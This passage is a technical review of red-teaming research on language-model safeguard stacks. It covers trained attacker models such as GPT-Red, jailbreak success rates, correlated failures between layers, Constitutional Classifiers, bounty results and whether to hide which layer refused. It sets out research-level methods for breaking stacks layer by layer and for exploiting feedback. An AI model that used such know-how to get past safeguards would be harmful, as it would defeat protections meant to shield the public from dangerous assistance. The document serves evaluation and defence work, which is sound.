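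The training clearly helped. In a copy of the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had run with human players, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries to the target. The team also ran each attacker three times on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both could carry lessons between tasks and choose which to try next. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

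It is harder to tell whether GPT-Red diagnoses anything. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others. They take this as evidence that the attacker had learned to inspect each opponent and tailor its attacks. However, trial and error could produce some of the same pattern.

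Better evidence comes from an example in which GPT-Red planned its queries to narrow down a set of possibilities step by step, much as half-splitting does. This is close to diagnosis, but one example doesn't show how often GPT-Red plans this way or how much its success depends on it.

### GPT-Red and human testers

In the copy of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for humans, according to a post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Both attacked GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

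OpenAI doesn't report matching the budgets of GPT-Red and the human players. GPT-Red could test and revise an attack against the target before submitting it. The human players could also see replies and try again, but OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts they made to reach the 13 percent. The post presents the figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper compares average attack success rates. If the human figure is an average over individual attempts, it will be lower than the share of scenarios that somebody eventually solved.

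Another result in the paper is a reason to be cautious about attributing the gap to a difference in reasoning. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and considerably better once it could query the target. So even an untrained attacker could outperform the humans when it had practice attempts. Those attempts gave it both more tries and more information, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

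The target was also a model on its own. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar test of newer models overstates what real attackers could achieve, because it leaves out protections around the model. They add that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it missed. The 84 percent is good evidence that a trained program can outdo an earlier pool of human attacks on a model, but it is weak evidence of whether programs or people would do better against a stack.

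GPT-Red attacked a target outside simulation once, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI first gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of the agent. After practicing on the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its assigned goals against the real agent. The professional hackers who studied a simpler program first also benefited from working on a substitute before attacking the real target.

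### When the successes came

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested how quickly automated attacks succeed against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

The most effective method was a search that revised its prompts over up to three steps, guided by scores for the target's replies. It succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0 percent against Fable 5 and 8.8 percent against Fable 5.1. Just over half of the successes against the two Fable models came at the first step: 247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1. (The main results give totals of 393 and 685, so the breakdown by step apparently uses a different count.)

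Franco concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns. That helps with planning a budget, but it doesn't show that feedback is useless, because independent repetition can produce the same pattern. Suppose 5 percent of requests had a 60 percent chance of success per try and the rest had none. Of the successes within three tries, 64 percent would come on the first, because the easy requests tend to succeed early. Franco ran no repetition baseline, so the study can't show whether the later steps did better or worse than fresh starts would have.

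A comparison of methods within the study has a related problem. An attack that reworked each request once, without feedback, succeeded on 7.6 percent of requests against Fable 5.1, compared with 8.8 percent for the search, which could send several prompts per request. If every request had the same 7.6 percent chance, at least one of three independent reworkings would succeed on about 21 percent of requests. The real figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but anything above 8.8 percent would beat the search.

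The single reworking did much worse than the search against the other two models, with success rates of 3.0 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.4 percent for Fable 5. Fixed disguises, which didn't change in response to the target's replies, succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of about 47,000 attempts on each of those models. Franco attributes the difference to adaptation, but the prompts also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

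The study does show that identifying the obstacle can change how a result is interpreted. Across the two methods that Franco used on all three models, Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7 and 10.1 percent. So Fable 5's advantage against the search came mostly from its empty replies. The researcher, not the attacker, identified this obstacle, after the attacks had finished. The study left out production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, which would probably lower all these rates.

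### How much comes from volume

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the budget directly. They ran five published attack programs on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 exchanges with the target per request, then with at most 10 exchanges, few retries and no restarts. All five programs revise their prompts after failures.

Across four target models, the tighter limit lowered the success rates of three of the programs by 12 to 36 percentage points, and those of the other two by no more than 8. Much of the apparent strength of the first three programs' methods therefore came from the number of attempts they were allowed. The ranking of the programs also depended on who judged success, which is another reason not to compare rates from separate papers.

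Zhang and colleagues also ran a test relevant to technique-cycling. One attacker used a different strategy from a prepared list on each run. Another used the same broad strategy every time and relied on random variation in what it wrote. The second attacker reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The first caught up gradually, and both ended with about the same success rate. A long list of named techniques may therefore add less than it seems to, at least when a single good approach already produces varied attempts.

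### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers call many of these attackers adaptive, but the word covers at least four properties. An attacker may make more attempts. It may have memory, so later attempts can draw on the results of earlier ones. It may start the test with learned skill, gained from training or better instructions. Or it may use explicit localization, choosing each attempt based on which layer stopped the previous one.

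Kramár and colleagues called their final set of attack prompts "Adaptive Red Teaming", although they had built it from single attempts, without any feedback.

| Comparison | What differed | Property isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues: revision against repetition | Memory and verdicts from two layers, with equal tries | None alone; memory and layer-level feedback together |
| Kramár and colleagues: old against new instructions | Instructions, with one try each | Learned skill |
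| Wallace and colleagues: sequential against independent attempts | Access to earlier attempts and their results, with equal queries | Memory, including detailed feedback |
| Wallace and colleagues: GPT-Red against GPT-5.5 | Specialist training, with equal queries | Learned skill |
| OpenAI: GPT-Red against humans | Attacker, training and possibly budget | None |
| Franco: first step against later steps | Number of tries and memory | None |
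| Zhang and colleagues: large against small budgets | Exchanges, retries and restarts | More tries |

Apart from *STACK*, these results support learned skill most consistently, since it improved attackers at both companies, while memory helped in one setting and hurt or barely helped in the other. Learned skill could include skill at diagnosis, but it could equally mean writing better first attempts, as it did when AlphaEvolve improved the Gemini attacker's instructions.

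Fuller reporting would make such comparisons easier. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation methods, recommends that multi-turn tests report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker sees hidden policy signals, and whether the conversation resets between trials. Readers need the turn limit to judge whether an attacker succeeded through skill or through many attempts, and they need to know about the policy signals to tell whether it had any direct information about what had blocked it.

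None of the comparisons in the table isolates the effect of explicit localization. The Gemini attacker came closest, because it received a verdict from each of the two layers, but it also received its failed prompts. If the verdicts helped and the old prompts hurt, the two effects could have canceled out. A comparison with an attacker that received the same kind of prompt history but only a single verdict of success or failure would have separated them.

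An attacking language model that is told which layer blocked its prompt may also fail to use that information, and revise the prompt in much the same way whichever layer it was. Checking this would require comparing the attacker's revisions after the monitor blocks a prompt with its revisions after the target model refuses one. If the revisions looked alike, the experiment would have tested an attacker that had layer-level feedback but did not use it for diagnosis.

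## Measurements of assembled safeguard stacks

Most of these automated attackers faced a single model or two layers of defense. In a larger stack, localization is much less useful if the layers share blind spots. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often real safeguards share them.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose one layer lets through a share p₁ of harmful inputs and another lets through a share p₂. The share that gets past both is

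p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 if a failure of one layer reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if they always fail together.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each input, a layer scores 1 if it lets the input through and 0 if it stops it. The covariance of the two layers' scores is the share of inputs that pass both, minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

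If each layer lets through 10 percent of harmful inputs, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. Two independent layers therefore let through 1 percent together. With a correlation of 0.5, they let through 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. The second layer then stops 45 percent of the harmful inputs that get past the first, rather than the 90 percent a developer would expect from multiplying the two rates.

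Correlation between the failures of two layers raises their joint failure rate proportionally more when the layers are strong. If each layer lets through 1 percent of attacks, a correlation of only 0.1 makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. If each lets through half, the same correlation raises the joint rate only from 25 percent to 27.5 percent.

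When the layers differ in strength, ρ cannot reach 1. For layers that let through 10 and 50 percent, its maximum is 0.33. At that value, everything that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one, so a correlation that sounds modest can mean that the weaker layer adds nothing.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures among checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4 percent of them, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both checks would have missed 1.4 percent of the actions, close to the measured 1.3 percent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 percent would both have missed 1.1 percent under independence, but they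 both missed 5.2 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

Yang also converts joint failures into an equivalent number of independent layers. Any two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on how Yang counted actions that a judge referred to a person. The rules plus one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

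This supports combining different kinds of safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a separate classifier in their production stack because the two seemed to pick up different signals. But nobody was attacking Yang's checks. Someone who knew the text-matching rules could write an action that matched none of them, and even without an attacker, the rules missed 53 percent on a set of actions they weren't written for.

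### Three ways to fail together

The phrase "fail together" becomes ambiguous when an attacker adapts to each safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that earlier work tended to confuse and measures all three on one stack.

The researchers mainly tested Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They put seven safeguards around it: two filters for odd-looking text, a guard classifier, two probes, a standing instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and a component that randomly alters several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies. An automated search then tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. It kept and recombined its best-scoring prompts and could check them against the safeguards it faced. The researchers ran the search three times against each safeguard alone, against the full stack, and against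 the model with no safeguard. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small open model from 2023.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's first quantity measures how often the same harmful requests succeed against different safeguards when an attacker tailors prompts to each safeguard separately. For example, a request is vulnerable at both layers if the search finds one prompt that gets it past a text filter and a different prompt that gets it past the guard classifier.

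But the guard classifier might block the first prompt, and the filter might block the second. The second quantity measures co-failure, which is what the formula describes: whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards. This quantity can be low when the first is high, as in this example, or the reverse.

The third quantity is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack, which neither of the other measurements can determine. The attacker may find a third prompt that passes every layer, or may fail because no such prompt exists. Some layers also change the prompt or the model's reply, so later layers receive inputs that they never received in separate tests.

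### The comparison with no safeguard

The model answers some harmful requests more readily than others, so two safeguards can fail on the same requests, and appear to share weaknesses, even when their weaknesses are unrelated.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked for this by comparing separate runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard. A request that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in another, with correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564 for the three pairs of runs, an average of 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to exceed that level before anyone could attribute their shared failures to the safeguards.

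None of the 15 pairs without the guard classifier had a correlation clearly above 0.620. Their correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and the five above 0.620 exceeded it by at most 0.026, much less than the spread among the three baseline figures. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the bare model cut the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

Compared against the baseline, the data can't show whether any two safeguards share a weakness of their own, and they don't show that the safeguards are independent. A correlation near 0.6 would have looked like strong evidence of shared blind spots if there had been no baseline.

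The six pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations of about 0.1 or less, but this isn't good evidence that the guard failed on different requests than the others did. The guard let through only 3 percent of attacks, while most of the others let through more than 70 percent. With rates that far apart, the correlation would be only about 0.1 even if every attack that got past the guard also got past the other member of the pair.

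The same comparison, in which the researchers sent 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, produced a second misleading result. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both had the same results as the model with no safeguard. That correlation could be mistaken for a sign that they shared every blind spot. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts.

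### One effective layer, until the attack changed

The table gives the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer from Vicuna and the share of 100 harmless prompts that got no answer. The second attack used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeded | Second attack succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
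| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Text-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Altered copies with a vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard classifier | 57% | Not tested | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | Not tested | 83% |

The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection against the first attack. It cut the attack's success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none of the prompts that the search produced.

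When only one of a stack's seven layers is an effective barrier, an attacker gains little from learning which layer blocked an attempt. In the earlier formulas, a layer that lets everything through makes the blind search no harder and adds only one attempt to the layer-by-layer search, so for this purpose the stack is close to a single layer.

The safeguards ranked differently against the second attack. Success against the guard classifier rose from 9 to 58 of 300 attempts, although the second attacker tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. With no safeguard, the second attack succeeded on just 67 of 300 attempts, so the guard gave little or no measurable protection against it. The instruction to refuse, which had been useless against the first attack, was now the most effective safeguard.

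A smaller search did better against the guard than a search thirty times its size, so volume can't explain the result. The attacker in the smaller search saw the model's replies, which may have helped it, but it also wrote prompts differently. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it isn't clear evidence for diagnosis.

### The whole stack and its parts

To test layering harder, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard classifier and attacked the other six safeguards together. The attack succeeded on 57.3 percent of attempts. The strongest of the six had let through 64.7 percent when tested alone, so adding the other five reduced the success rate by about seven percentage points.

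Multiplying the six separate rates would have given an estimate of about 14 percent. This would be a bad estimate even if the safeguards were unrelated, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times.

As a better prediction, the researchers used the share of requests on which the attack had beaten all six safeguards when each was tested separately. That share was 47.3 percent, still ten points below the real result. The real result was also higher than predicted for four pairs of safeguards, and none of those pairs performed better than its stronger safeguard alone.

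Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between layers, but chance could explain much of them. An attack that succeeds on 74 percent of requests won't succeed on exactly the same ones each time. With the baseline correlation of 0.620, the formula predicts that two runs against the bare model would both succeed on about 67 percent of requests (0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26). The prediction would therefore be seven points too low even with no safeguards to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs were 6.7 to 8.7 points. Requiring success in six separate runs should lower the prediction further.

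The practical advice holds whichever explanation is right, because combining the results of separate tests in this way made the stack look safer than it was, and only an attack on the assembled stack revealed the difference.

### The price in false refusals

Overlap between layers lets more attacks through, but it also reduces the number of harmless requests refused. If two layers each refuse 10 percent of harmless requests, together they refuse 19 percent if their refusals are independent and 14.5 percent if their refusals have a correlation of 0.5. A new layer that catches attacks the others miss may therefore also refuse harmless requests the others would have allowed.

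When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the layers change how the model generates its reply, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that combining them produced refusals that neither caused alone. Chance is a less likely explanation because the figure was identical in all three runs.

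Against the first attack, the guard classifier alone let through 9 of 300 attempts and refused 26 percent of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced the successful attempts only to 7 but more than tripled the refusals. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack answered two.

The 100 harmless prompts are much harder than ordinary conversation because they were counterparts to the harmful requests. The middle-layer probe refused 26 of them at a threshold meant to block 1 percent of general instructions. Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. That figure and the 83 percent come from such different requests that comparing them is little help in judging which stack is better designed.

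Other work shows that layering need not reduce usefulness so much. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested many combinations of safeguards and chose three that balanced protection against usefulness. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, these cut attack success by 85 to 100 percent and rejected 1.2 to 8 percent of 250 harmless prompts.

Their work also shows diminishing returns from adding guards. In tests on two older models, the best single input guard cut attack success by 80 percent, the best pair they tested by 87, the best three by 94, and all four by 95. But they selected the attacks for their success against undefended models, so the results may not hold against attackers who adapt to the safeguards.

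In some stacks, most layers rarely act on harmless traffic. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defenses against the planting of false information in an AI agent's memory, with no attack present. Together they increased the use of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 4.5 percent. They caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Two never blocked anything, so they had no opportunity to do harm. A third withheld at least one stored memory on 15 percent of questions, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown. A blind check of 50 withheld memories found good reason for withholding only two.

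### How defenders find the layer that works

A developer can diagnose a stack by removing one layer at a time, or running each layer alone, to see which one blocks the attacks. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) sampled 19 layered defenses for AI agents and found that 16 had their components measured this way.

Removal can mislead, because it also changes what happens to the inputs that the missing layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested this on a system from their own research group, which screens text passing between AI agents and outside tools. Its early stages send borderline inputs to a classifier. They ran 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, and switched the classifier off in three ways:

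- The system treated the borderline inputs as allowed, subject to its later checks. This changed 674 decisions.
- The inputs stayed unresolved, and the system blocked them unless another rule released them. This changed 135 decisions.
- The system treated a missing verdict as "malicious". This changed 12 decisions.

The classifier was the same in each case, so a developer could report its contribution as large or negligible by choosing how to define "off".

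They then kept the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a constant. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, and always answering "harmless" changed 140. The classifier's verdicts could affect only these 152 decisions, because other rules determined the rest. All 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that always answered "malicious", and installing a much stronger classifier changed very little.

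This substitution isolates the classifier's verdicts and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, whereas removing the classifier could also break other parts of the system.

A test can also give a layer undeserved credit. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested simulated AI services with different defenses. A limit on the number of requests appeared to prevent leaks of sensitive information, but it had only stopped the test before the step that would have caused a leak.

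A safeguard can also block many attacks without adding much protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost all of those would have failed without it. The text-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded. Yang similarly found that an extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20 percent but did not improve the stack as a whole, because a group of three language-model judges would have caught everything the new rules caught.

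Even a sound measurement applies only to the attacks tested. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of their first attack, the instruction to refuse stopped no attacks and caused the most false refusals, so a developer relying on that test alone would have seen it as an obvious layer to remove. However, it was the best safeguard against their second attack.

Outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) divide safeguards into four checkpoints and infer which one failed from the kind of prompt that succeeded, without observing the checkpoints.

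### From small, old models to current systems

Alotaibi and Ahmed could measure correlations between safeguard failures because Vicuna was weak. Such a correlation is undefined for a safeguard that never fails.

Llama-2 was already too resistant to attack for some of the comparisons. The first attack succeeded on only 15 percent of attempts without safeguards, and the three baseline correlations (0.504, 0.237 and 0.171) varied too much to serve as a standard. The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attempts. Without the guard classifier, the stack let through 6.3 percent, compared with a predicted 1.3 percent, while the strongest remaining layer alone let through 5.3 percent. But Llama-2 refused half the harmless prompts even without safeguards, and the full stack refused all of them.

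The specific rates shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems, which have stronger models, and classifiers trained and tuned to work together. The experiments also used single prompts, while real attackers can hold long conversations. Difficulty explained 71 percent of the average correlation on Vicuna but only 34 percent on Llama-2, so even the reasons for shared failure differ between two models of the same size and period.

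The formula applies to any two layers, as long as both rates and the correlation come from the same set of inputs. A comparison with no safeguard is probably still needed, because some requests will be easier than others on any model. Yang's judges included GPT-5.5 and recent Claude models, yet they missed many of the same actions, which suggests that newer models aren't automatically independent checks. That test had no adaptive attacker, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker could exploit the overlap.

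Neither study compared an attacker who knew which layer had blocked a prompt with one who didn't. Alotaibi and Ahmed's search could test its prompts against the safeguards throughout, so their results are relevant to well-informed attackers but don't show how much that information helps.

Measuring correlation in a strong stack would take many more attempts. If two layers each let through one attack in 1,000, then 100,000 attack prompts would produce an average of 0.1 joint failures if the layers were independent, and about 10 if their correlation were 0.1. A developer could tell these two cases apart, but only by running both layers on every prompt, including those the first layer blocked.

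## Tests of deployed systems and what defenders changed

Companies rarely publish how often the layers of a commercial stack fail together, but some publish the results of attacks on the whole stack. Anthropic has done so for several generations of safeguards and has described in its papers what it changed from one generation to the next.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense with one classifier before the model and another after it. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. A language model writes harmless and harmful examples from the rules, software translates and paraphrases them for variety, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the rules and generate new examples. After every token, the output classifier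 predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply midway.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90 percent confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

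In one reported attack that seemed to get past the output classifier, the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this leak, and an attacker who credited a clever prompt would have been wrong about why the attack worked.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A more usable version added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic and 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. This version refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the stricter prototype, so the paper's best evidence of strength comes from a different system than its best evidence of low overhead. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on its first-generation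 classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

### Judging a reply in context

An output-only classifier has to give the same text the same score wherever it appears. "Heat it gently, then add the second one a little at a time" is harmless in a custard recipe but may be dangerous in another context. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt, so it can score that sentence differently depending on the conversation.

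If the prompt and the reply are checked separately, an attacker may be able to solve the two problems one at a time, like the parts in Ashby's example. With an exchange classifier, the problems interact, because changing the prompt can change the score of the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found four attacks on the older stack that drew answers to all eight target questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives. By the red-teamers' own account, these took 27 hours on average. They found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Disguising the requests also made the model's answers worse, so someone who gets past every layer may still get faulty chemistry. Under two attacks of the general type that had caused problems for the older stack, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74 percent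 to 32 and 49 percent.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by screening traffic with a smaller classifier first, and then by using a probe as the screener.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
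| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found its one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The production system clearly uses less compute, but it is harder to establish that it is also stronger, because the vulnerability counts are so small. If it had been exactly as weak as the oldest system, there would still have been about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it had been as weak as the exchange classifier, the chance would have been 48 percent. At most, these numbers support the conclusion that Anthropic cut the safeguards' compute to about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's without making them obviously weaker.

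The size of the improvement in false refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which suggests a drop of almost nine-tenths. The drop is about a third when measured against their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073 percent of traffic.

### Forty times the effort

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured progress by how long an expert needs to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the first model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the second. The jailbreaks got the first model to comply with 98 percent of requests and the second with 89 percent. By the time of the report, the Institute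 had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The 40-fold figure compares different tasks, because the expert found and applied a public attack in the first test but had to invent one in the second. Much of the increase may therefore come from having to develop a new attack once known techniques stop working, and a developer might produce a similar jump just by blocking the best-known attacks. The figure also compares only two models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the Institute's red team, calls time-to-jailbreak "a pretty rough metric".

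Models of the same age also differ widely. Davies says one provider's latest model took about 30 minutes to break, while another's took five hours. A single model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies credits the progress to companies' spending on safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In the Institute's data from its contest with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

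Figures from 2026 don't continue the earlier trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This is close to the seven hours from 2025, but the type of misuse was different. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

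### Fable 5 under attack

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (June 2026) describes more varied tests than the earlier papers. Testers tried to get the model to carry out cyberattack tasks that somewhat older Claude models could usually complete. Fable 5 almost certainly had the ability to complete them too, so a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked.

An unnamed outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-prompt requests, both plain and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none. The AI Security Institute attacked the same launch version of the safeguards, using manual and automated methods, and found a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, though not reliably through a whole one. The Institute warned against comparing these times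 with its earlier results because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period.

A developer who stopped after testing the 30 known jailbreaks would have recorded perfect protection against single requests. This supports the claim that cycling through techniques alone can overstate safety. It is weaker evidence for diagnosis, because the Institute's testers also had automation and unusual expertise, and Anthropic doesn't describe how the testers chose their attempts.

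A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. Participants attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They broke two of the simpler tasks but found no universal jailbreak. A private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

Bounty participants couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, so they gained less from solving a stack piece by piece. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back and try something else after a block, and it had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 73 percent of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57 percent against Opus 4.8 and 5 percent against Fable 5. Keeping partial progress was therefore not enough to defeat this stack. Part of the drop probably reflects Fable 5's wide safety margin, since a classifier that blocks more harmless work will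 also block more attacks.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports similar robustness on a revised version of this test. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and completed no exploit using that model alone.

That works out at one request every 41 seconds. The red-teamers in Cunningham and colleagues' final test averaged one every 32 seconds, and participants in the public bounty averaged about one every 36. At this pace, testers can't have thought much about the previous failure before most requests, although a tester may think for ten minutes and then let a script send hundreds. Published totals of hours and attempts don't show how much time went into diagnosis, so a large total may include very little of it.

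People also disagreed about whether Fable 5 had been broken. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) declared that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed. SecurityWeek reported one hacker's public claim to have extracted sensitive information and Anthropic's reply that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic counts an attack as a true jailbreak only if it gets past the core safeguards and provides meaningful help. A critic could reasonably consider an attack successful even if it doesn't meet that standard.

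### Hiding which layer acted

Attackers who break a layered defense one layer at a time need to know which layer blocked each attempt, so an obvious defense is to hide this information. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) recommend giving every refusal the same format and response time, whichever layer produced it.

Uniform refusals hide which layer blocked a request. They slow a system because the fastest layer has to wait for the slowest. A system that displays replies as it writes them may also have to hold text back. Uniform refusals do nothing against brute force, which doesn't use information about which layer blocked a request, and a patient attacker may still recover some of that information through other tests.

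When a refusal doesn't say that a safeguard caused it, honest users lose more than attackers do. Someone who asks about a protein and gets a stock apology can't tell whether to rephrase the question, use another model or apply to a program that gives vetted professionals wider access. The developer also gets less useful reports of false refusals.

Anthropic mostly tells Fable users when a classifier has blocked them, but at launch it made an exception for requests about building advanced AI models. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted the original wording, which said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fortune (2026) reported criticism of the limits on AI researchers and developers. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had changed the system card to say that these safeguards would switch to an Opus model, as its other new safeguards do.

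Outside auditors have a similar problem. If every refusal looks alike, they can measure how often the stack fails but can't tell that one layer is stopping nearly all the attacks, as the guard classifier did for Vicuna. Developers can give some auditors more information than the public gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers live classifier scores, details of the architecture, and versions of the system ranging from unprotected to fully protected (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation). Anthropic says this access helped testers choose promising targets instead of searching blindly.

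This is a sensible compromise, but academics and journalists still see only what the public sees, and the company decides whom to trust. Anthropic has not published a comparison of testers with and without the scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Making layers hard to separate

Overlapping layers can frustrate an attacker even when the blocking layer is no secret. The exchange classifier does this by judging both halves of the conversation. For suspicious exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues' production system also combines two scores into one:

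final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The total of the two scores determines whether the system blocks the exchange. If both scores are moderately high, neither component alone causes the block, and an attacker who lowers one score a little may see no change in the result. In the earlier model of layer-by-layer search, this is like reducing the chance that a solved layer stays solved.

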